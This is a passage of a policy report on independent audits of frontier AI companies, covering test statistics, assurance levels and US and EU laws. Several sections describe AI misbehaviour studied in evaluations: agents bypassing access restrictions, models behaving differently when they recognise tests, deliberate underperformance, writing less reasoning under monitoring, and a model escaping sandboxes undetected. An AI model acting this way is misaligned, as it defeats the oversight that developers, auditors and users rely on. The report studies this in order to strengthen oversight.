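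0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

so the testers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent. As a rule of thumb, after *n* clean trials the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

A bound of 0.1 percent still allows up to about 1,000 bypasses in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a bypass. At ten cents a trial, this would cost $300,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford. The testers would find it much harder to come up with three million situations that differ in ways that matter.

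The formula assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios run 100 times each, and the agent either always or never misbehaves in any given scenario. The repeats then add no information, so the testers effectively have 30 trials and the upper bound is nearly 10 percent. Real agents fall between this case and full independence, so a report of 3,000 clean runs should also disclose the number of scenarios.

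The upper bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose every test folder was clearly marked as private, but 10 percent of the restrictions on customers' systems are less obvious, and the agent bypasses 5 percent of those. Its overall rate is then 0.5 percent, or 5,000 bypasses in a million uses, which is five times the upper bound, because the bound was calculated only for clearly marked folders. Testers can reduce this error by basing test situations on logs from earlier versions of the agent, though customers may not want outsiders to see their files.

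### Models that recognise a test

A test that closely resembles real use can still mislead if the model notices a difference. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is now common. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of episodes in one AISI test before release. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being tested.

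The 96 percent figure may be less worrying than it sounds. A model that suspected a test just as often in real use would have no basis for behaving differently there. An auditor needs to know whether the model's behaviour changes, and the evidence on that is mixed.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose. For example, an agent that thinks a locked folder is a test of persistence might try harder to get in.

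The researchers then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the true purpose of the test improved their results substantially, and telling them a false purpose made the results substantially worse.

peralice found a large effect in the direction that auditors usually fear. In one scenario, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on a single scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative.

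The two results may be compatible. The sentence that peralice added also revealed that the test was about behaviour, so Fable 5.2 may have reacted to the test's purpose rather than to being tested. If so, auditors should worry most about tests whose purpose is easy to guess, such as a scenario with a locked folder and a conveniently placed password. They also can't correct for the problem by assuming that every model behaves worse in real use, since OpenAI's six models behaved better.

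Developers can measure the gap directly by comparing tests with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. Researchers can also intervene inside the model. In 2025 Anthropic's staff suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more in some cases. This is useful evidence that recognising a test affected its behaviour, but nobody can be sure that such an intervention removes all of the recognition and changes nothing else.

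Deliberate underperformance is a related problem for capability tests. In 2025 AISI had one team of researchers alter some of five models to underperform under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify the altered models. A little extra training on the task restored the altered models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the unaltered models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. Such training is therefore more useful for measuring a model's ability than for detecting deliberate underperformance.

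### Monitoring agents at work

Watching the agent while people use it becomes more important if tests before release can mislead. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one AI model reviews another's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. A monitor might detect that the coding agent plans to use someone else's password and stop it in time.

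In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how such oversight might change. The institute's tests since then have found several signs of decline. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

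One reason is that models need to write less of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. A monitor can't read reasoning that the model doesn't write. OpenAI has also found that its agents write noticeably less when they learn that a monitor is watching.

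AISI also told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of episodes in which the model refused to try. With those included, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of episodes. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off and told it to escape. The result therefore measures the model's ability to escape, not how often it would try during ordinary work. It is still a reason to doubt a developer that monitors only the model's actions and reports finding nothing.

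AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour requires long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability. This applies directly to the coding agent, because the tenant's lawyers, the insurer and the developer's own engineers would all rely on the same records.

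Outsiders could test the monitors as well as the models. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and check specific claims, such as that monitors cover every internal use of its agents and would detect an agent that went rogue. Apollo Research, the testing organisation behind the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Evaluators could check detection by staging misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitors catch. To check coverage, they would need a complete list of where the developer runs its agents, which only the developer can supply.

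## Access, levels of assurance and keeping a finding valid

Evaluators who rely on a developer's own list of its agents must trust it to leave nothing out. Any audit of an AI company depends on some trust in the company, and readers need to know how much. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits largely by how much the auditor trusts the company. They range from AAL-1, where the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value, to AAL-4, where the auditor assumes the company will cheat whenever it can.

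### What an auditor can see

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs, as a customer does. The coding agent's auditor could give it a task near a locked folder and see whether the agent gets into the folder.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model reached its output, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it gave to possible next words. The auditor might learn that the agent noticed a password in a nearby file and decided against using it.

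White-box access covers the weights, the architecture and all of the model's internal activity, so the auditor can use probes and similar methods. Brundage and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to related material, including training data, source code, logs and versions of the model without safeguards.

These categories overlap in practice. The paper defines written reasoning as grey-box material, but also includes it in AAL-1, which is supposed to be limited to black-box access. Anyone relying on an audit should therefore ask exactly what the auditor saw.

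Auditors also need access to the organisation, through minutes, incident reports, decision records and interviews with staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks the interviews matter most. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. That is an exaggeration, but interviews can fill gaps in the documents. If a release record shows only that someone approved version 4.2 of the agent, an auditor can ask the engineer who ran the tests whether that person read the results first.

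### The four levels

| Level | Typical duration | Access | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Grey-box access, safety documents, samples of logs, staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access, and any system, document or employee | Several million dollars a year |
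| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the hardware and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They give a single estimate for the top two levels, which looks low for AAL-4 because that level requires several independent teams of auditors.

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, briefly tries to break the safeguards, and interviews a few key people. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit can miss abilities that appear only under skilled elicitation, gaps between a company's documents and its practice, and anything the company conceals. Fortune (2026) describes this level as similar to the external evaluations that AI companies already use. The paper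 acknowledges that this work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, attacks the safeguards at length and looks for deliberate underperformance. The auditor also compares the company's rules with records of what it did. A typical conclusion is that the auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this product. An audit at this level should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. It can miss secret training runs, sophisticated fraud and problems in anything the auditor did not sample.

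At AAL-3, auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them and account for its computing power. They could conclude that the company has done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. They would still miss deception that involved tampering with their monitoring equipment or collusion between several parties. Someone other than the company must pay them.

AAL-4 takes its standard of proof from arms control. Inspectors arrive at short notice, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They might confirm that a company obeyed a ban on training for certain dangerous capabilities, and they should miss only methods of evasion that no expert had thought of. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need this level.

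For now they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

### The level that the coding agent needs

An AAL-1 auditor could refute the claim that the agent stops *whenever* it meets an access restriction, but no level could prove it.

A more realistic claim is the one in the developer's safety case, that version 4.2 with the freezing software gets past fewer than 1 in 1,000 restrictions. An AAL-1 auditor could count bypasses in a test, but would have to take the developer's word that customers get the same software. An AAL-2 auditor could check that and repeat a sample of the developer's 5,000 attempts to beat the software. The auditor could also search logs for successful logins with passwords the user never supplied, which was the weak point in the safety case. AAL-2 is therefore the lowest level that could reasonably settle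 the claim.

That assumes the developer is honest. If it might be secretly selling a few large customers a version without the freezing software, the auditor would need AAL-3. AAL-4 would be unnecessarily expensive for a claim about folder permissions.

The assurance levels mainly address deception by companies and help less with a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. For the coding agent, a good sample of logs from real use may be more useful than a higher assurance level.

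### Correct findings that mislead

Suppose an AAL-2 auditor confirms the rate for version 4.2. The finding could be correct and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens.

"Portfolio blindness" means judging a company by its most visible model. The developer's engineers may use an experimental agent with wider permissions and no software to freeze it, which an auditor of the public product would never see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the breach of Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

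A finding can also go out of date through "configuration drift", for example when a new tool lets the agent access passwords it could not access during the audit.

AI agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Suppose one agent summarises a company's files for new employees and includes a password in the summary. A second agent reads the summary and uses the password to log in, as if the user had supplied it. An auditor who tested each agent alone might find nothing wrong with either. Testing a model alone can also overstate the risk, because strong controls can make a model with bad tendencies fairly safe to use.

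The last error is to assume that the whole company is secure because its product is well guarded. The developer may check every customer's identity but keep the agent's weights on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied the weights could run the agent without the freezing software, so the auditor's finding about that software would no longer provide much assurance.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should mainly assess the company as a whole. This is right for a regulator worried about stolen weights or secret experiments. A bank choosing a coding agent has a narrower question. It may learn more from a precise finding about one product than from a general verdict on its maker, as long as the auditor states clearly what the finding leaves out.

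### The developer's case against deep access

Developers have good reasons to be wary of showing auditors everything. If a thief copies a model's weights, the company can't get the copies back. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. An auditor who works for several rivals might carry ideas from one to another. Privacy law limits who can see some training data, and export controls may keep certain information from foreign auditors.

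Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for not publishing all of the company's safety information. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

Most of the legal methods for protecting a company's secrets during an audit come from other industries. Auditors can sign confidentiality agreements that make them liable for leaks, and work at the company's offices on its computers. The company can also divide its secrets among several auditors so that none sees everything. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" often studies the other company's confidential figures but takes no part in decisions where knowing them could give the buyer an unfair advantage.

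The technical answers aim to let an auditor check something without seeing all of it:

- A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer chip. The developer's model and the auditor's questions can meet there without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only with small models that no customer uses.
- A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that shows a statement to be true and reveals nothing else. A developer could in principle prove that its training data met a certain condition while keeping the data secret. Such proofs still take too much computing power for routine use on large models.
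- A data diode is a one-way connection. It could send an auditor a few agreed figures from a data centre, such as how much computing power went into training, and let nothing back in.

More than a hundred researchers and engineers discussed such methods at a meeting in May, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

There is a strong case against giving auditors copies of a model's weights, but they rarely need copies because they can run their tests on the developer's machines. The case against sharing meeting minutes and allowing interviews is weaker, because companies already show comparable secrets to accountants and potential buyers.

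Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to do this. Auditors can hide distinctive strings of text among the questions and later check whether a new model has learned those strings.

### Checking that customers get the tested model

Meta's experimental entry on the LMArena leaderboard showed that the model people test may not be the one the public gets. At AAL-2, auditors are supposed to check for this by comparing statistical signatures.

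An auditor might ask the audited model many times to name a colour and find that 60 percent of the answers are "blue". The auditor then asks the public product 100 times, using an ordinary customer's account, and gets "blue" 45 times. Chance typically moves the count about five above or below the expected 60, so a shortfall of 15 suggests that the product differs from the audited model. The auditor would repeat the test with many other questions before making an accusation.

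A mismatch can have an innocent cause, since some companies switch to a compressed version of a model when their servers are busy and do not tell users. The signature may also still match after a company changes a filter or the model's instructions. Brundage and colleagues note that little research has examined whether outsiders can detect such changes.

Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, reported in August that frontier models adapt to who the user appears to be. Krywko writes that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. An auditor who writes from a recognisable address could mistake this adaptation for a different model.

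Cryptography offers a stricter check. The developer runs the file of weights through a standard function that produces a short string of characters, which almost certainly changes if any weight does. The auditor records the string during the audit, and security hardware in the data centre later reports the string for the model that is running. If the auditor can trust the hardware, comparing the two strings would show whether the weights are the same. The check would cover the freezing software only if the developer included that software in the calculation.

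### When a finding expires

Since AI systems change so often, Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds. An auditor might say that the finding about the coding agent is valid only while:

- the weights and standing instructions are the ones the auditor tested;
- the freezing software is switched on for every customer;
- the agent has no tools that it lacked during the audit.

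If one of these conditions fails, the finding is flagged or downgraded until the auditor has looked at the change. Some things need checking more often than others. Software can watch the product's settings continuously, while a yearly visit may be enough for management and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident can trigger a special review.

Auditors do not yet agree on how large a change must be before it matters. If the coding agent changed every two weeks and each change required a new AAL-1 audit at $300,000, the developer would pay $7.8 million a year, which could well be more than AAL-3 costs. It would be cheaper to rerun 3,000 standard trials after each update, for about $300 at ten cents a trial, and call the auditor back only if the results change. The auditor would have to keep replacing some of the trials, or the developer could learn to pass them.

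Expiry might also lead a developer to delay repairing a hole in its freezing software if the repair would suspend a valuable finding. The auditor could avoid this by letting the developer release urgent repairs first and reviewing them within a few days.

### Levels reached so far

Brundage and colleagues count METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's co-authors work at METR, so this classification was not independent. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

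The broadest attempt since then is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models, read their unedited reasoning and see non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop.

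METR's assessment probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It went beyond AAL-1 by examining companies and their internal models, but the assessment window lasted only a month, and any company could have withdrawn silently before approving what METR published about it. METR says that, in a separate exercise, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

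In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team deeper, "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Brundage and colleagues had suggested embedding auditors in this way as a low-tech step towards the highest assurance levels. But Anthropic can still require some redactions, whereas AAL-3 calls for an oversight body that receives the full reports.

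The same evaluator can work at very different depths. Five days after that announcement, METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers state that they worked only from the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, published two weeks later, drew on eleven weeks of interviews and internal data. Someone who knew only that METR had "reviewed" Anthropic could not tell how deep either review went, which is a good argument for printing the level of assurance on every report.

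On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

More audits will probably follow. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work, so a company could apparently keep it by signing a contract for a short AAL-1 audit.

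### Objections to the scheme

Buck, of the research organisation Redwood, finds it "pretty weird" that proposals like this one combine two jobs: generating facts, for example by attacking the freezing software, and judging what all the facts imply about risk. These jobs need different skills, and Buck sees little benefit in giving both to the same organisation. Brundage and colleagues partly meet this objection, because a lead auditor can hire specialists. But if both jobs share a single grade, readers could still miss a weak test that was analysed carefully, or a careless analysis of a strong test. An auditor could avoid that by grading the two separately.

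Brundage and colleagues think auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. Buck agrees that a company with something to hide benefits if auditors don't, but points out that harsh assumptions can damage an assessor's credibility. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, gave Google a poor score for security because the company had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then took the ratings less seriously. An auditor could avoid both problems by reporting "no access" as a separate result and letting customers and regulators decide how concerned to be.

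Closeness to a company can also weaken an auditor's judgement. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that giving auditors desks beside the staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". METR has experienced a milder form of the problem. It admits that it needs good relations with companies, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for any of its risk assessments, but METR still depends on companies for access.

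Auditors who charge AI developers fees may have too few clients to be independent. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's income counts as a threat to independence. If all six companies in the White House agreement hired the same firm and paid it equally, each would provide about 17 percent of the firm's income from this work. The firm could lower that share by also auditing smaller AI companies, but if two firms divided the six equally, each client's share would rise to 33 percent.

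## What current laws require

Six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors, but they face no penalty if they don't. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of the largest developers. Other governments already require developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents.

Current laws differ in whether someone has to check an AI developer's paperwork, its practice or the model itself. For a coding agent, checking paperwork means confirming that the developer has published a safety framework, and checking practice means finding out whether its staff follow it. Checking the model means giving the agent a task near a locked folder and watching what it does. American laws mostly cover paperwork and practice.

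### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. It had passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

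The law deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

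From January 1, 2028, a large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, such as its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of its weights and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor's report has to include:

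- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the framework;
- the methods and information that the auditor used;
- who did the work, and any conflicts of interest.

The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. That clearly rules out owning shares, but it may not rule out a consulting contract like the one Arthur Andersen had with Enron. The developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, but can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them at the developer's offices.

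Suppose this law covers the coding agent's developer. The developer's framework commits it to test each version on 40 practice networks, and to sell only to identified customers if the agent breaks into ten or more. The auditor would check that staff ran the test and that the company restricted sales if required. The law doesn't require the auditor to assess whether ten is a sensible threshold, or whether a more skilled tester would have got the agent into 15 networks. If the developer raised the threshold to 20, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and the auditor would then use the new threshold.

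The audit would probably not cover the developer's claim about access restrictions, because an agent that opens a payroll folder is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so promises that used to be voluntary are now enforceable. But this also rewards vagueness, as the standard for DNA software did, because a developer that promises "appropriate testing" is much harder to catch breaking its word than one that promises 40 networks.

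Auditors check compliance with a section that also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore reasonably want to test a developer's written claim that its agent can't help an amateur attack a power company. However, a developer that made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds has not broken the law even if the claim is wrong, so an auditor may decide that reading the developer's own test results is enough.

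The text of the Illinois act limits the audit to the section on frameworks, so the auditor doesn't have to check compliance with the separate sections on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the whole act.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must generally describe what it removed and why. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Legislators apparently expected officials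 to obtain one sometimes, because they exempted any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests. The attorney general could probably demand a copy in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and those might be in the redacted passages.

Only the attorney general can sue, and fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. It is also about the minimum that Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. The law doesn't specify a level of assurance, so a developer could comply with something much cheaper.

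### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, are much like the Illinois law. Both require large developers to publish a framework, issue a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither state requires an independent audit.

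*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Verification is still weak, and *Trust but Verify* argues that California needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. If the coding agent's developer published a good framework and then ignored it, California might find out only from an employee or an accident.

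Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU AI Act with these laws because developers mostly assess and report on themselves, which is true of the routine duties. The EU act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

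Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Most leading developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories write a framework, as in the United States. They also agree to have independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

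The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can demand access to the model. It gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Of the laws now in force, this one gives a regulator the clearest power to examine the model itself. The Commission may not use this power often, and its evaluators would face the same difficulties with elicitation and evaluation awareness as anyone else. The penalties are much larger than in Illinois. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

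### Licensed and registered auditors

Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors. California does roughly the reverse, regulating auditors without requiring audits. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 lets private, independent verification organisations assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

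*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1. The state's Government Operations Agency will direct it, and IVOs will need suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for advanced safety. McNerney's description of the signed law mentions only working groups that help identify standards.

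Verification under SB 813 is voluntary, so a developer confident in its agent may hire an IVO to impress customers, while one with something to hide can decline. California could end up with competent auditors but few audits of the companies that most need them. Illinois may instead have too few competent auditors in 2028, when every large developer will need one with experience of hiring people who understand frontier safety.

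Virginia has so far only ordered a study. DLA Piper identifies the enacted law as SB 384, which directs state officials to evaluate whether an IVO system would be feasible and what effect it would have. Other accounts refer to HB 797, perhaps because Virginia's two chambers often pass matching bills.

### The bills in Congress

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft. It covers transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. It would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody has formally introduced it.

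The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, praised the draft for setting a national standard, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the draft would put Washington in charge of most oversight, even though Congress has tried several times to protect the public from AI and achieved little. In Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout calls the ban on state laws "incredibly broad".

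On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to two House committees the same day. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress begins on January 3. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September. The company had supported state laws before, but never a federal requirement for outside assessment.

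The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of examination. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its own framework. This resembles the Illinois audit, except that the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The coding agent's developer would then find it harder to pass an audit by promising only "appropriate testing".

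A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. It would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. The IVO would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and officials could demand the unredacted report. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation. The commerce secretary could also suspend the use or development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

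The bill counts safeguards as "good enough" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the coding agent is worth $5 billion a year to its users. Taken literally, the definition would let it pass with almost a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The IVO would also have to estimate that chance, and its estimate would be a guess, much like a jury's under Weil's proposal for punitive damages.

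In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a staff member of Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), calls verification an "independent crash test" of AI products rather than an audit of whether a company kept its word. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this than the Illinois law does. It would require applicants for an IVO licence to set out their benchmarks and methods, and developers to give IVOs access to systems and staff. But the bill doesn't expressly require an IVO to run its own tests on a model.

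It would also protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. This might persuade more firms to enter a risky new market, but it would give them less reason to be careful. The department would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that approved an inadequately protected model, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it.

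Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill would block state laws immediately, while the market for IVOs would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support this objection. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year after it licensed the first available IVO, so the first assessment might start 18 months or more after the bill became law. Even ordinary audits would not have to begin for a year.

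### California's next bill and conflicting state rules

On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1) to strengthen SB 53. The bill is at the very beginning of the legislative process, and the session starts in earnest on January 4 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

California's ASSURE Act would require developers to assess catastrophic risk both before they use a frontier model internally and before they release it (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). The state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Its Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, for example to contain an incident.

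State-assigned evaluators would avoid one weakness of the Illinois audit, which is that the developer picks the auditor. They would also be present when the coding agent's developer tested a new version, instead of reading about it up to a year later. How much they could find out would depend on their access, their skill and whether they had time to run their own tests.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly supports AB 1, on the expectation that legislators will fix its technical problems. Mowshowitz also supports SB 27, a more aggressive bill introduced the same day, which would limit the share of computing power that companies can use for AI research and development.

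Supporters of federal legislation think states should not each write their own rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters warns of a "fifty-state patchwork". A developer can't train a separate model for each state, so it would have to satisfy every state's rules at once.

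So far the three states' rules differ more than they conflict. A developer that reports an incident to all three within 72 hours meets the Illinois and New York deadlines and is well ahead of California's. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as a de facto national standard, although developers still have to plan for the differences. The extra paperwork is a modest burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. All three states let developers comply through an equivalent federal standard, though Illinois accepts only one that requires audits at least as strict as its own.

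The objection will be stronger if states start controlling how companies develop models. If California ordered a developer to suspend an internal model and Illinois did not, the company would have to obey the stricter state or move the work. The FRONTIER Act would prevent some of these differences by barring states from imposing new duties on developers about transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. That would probably block California's embedded evaluators, even though the federal bill has no equivalent for smaller frontier developers.

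### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting lets officials learn about an accident soon after it happens, without waiting for the next scheduled audit, and perhaps warn other developers. What a company has to report depends mainly on how the law defines an incident.

In Illinois, a "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
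- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

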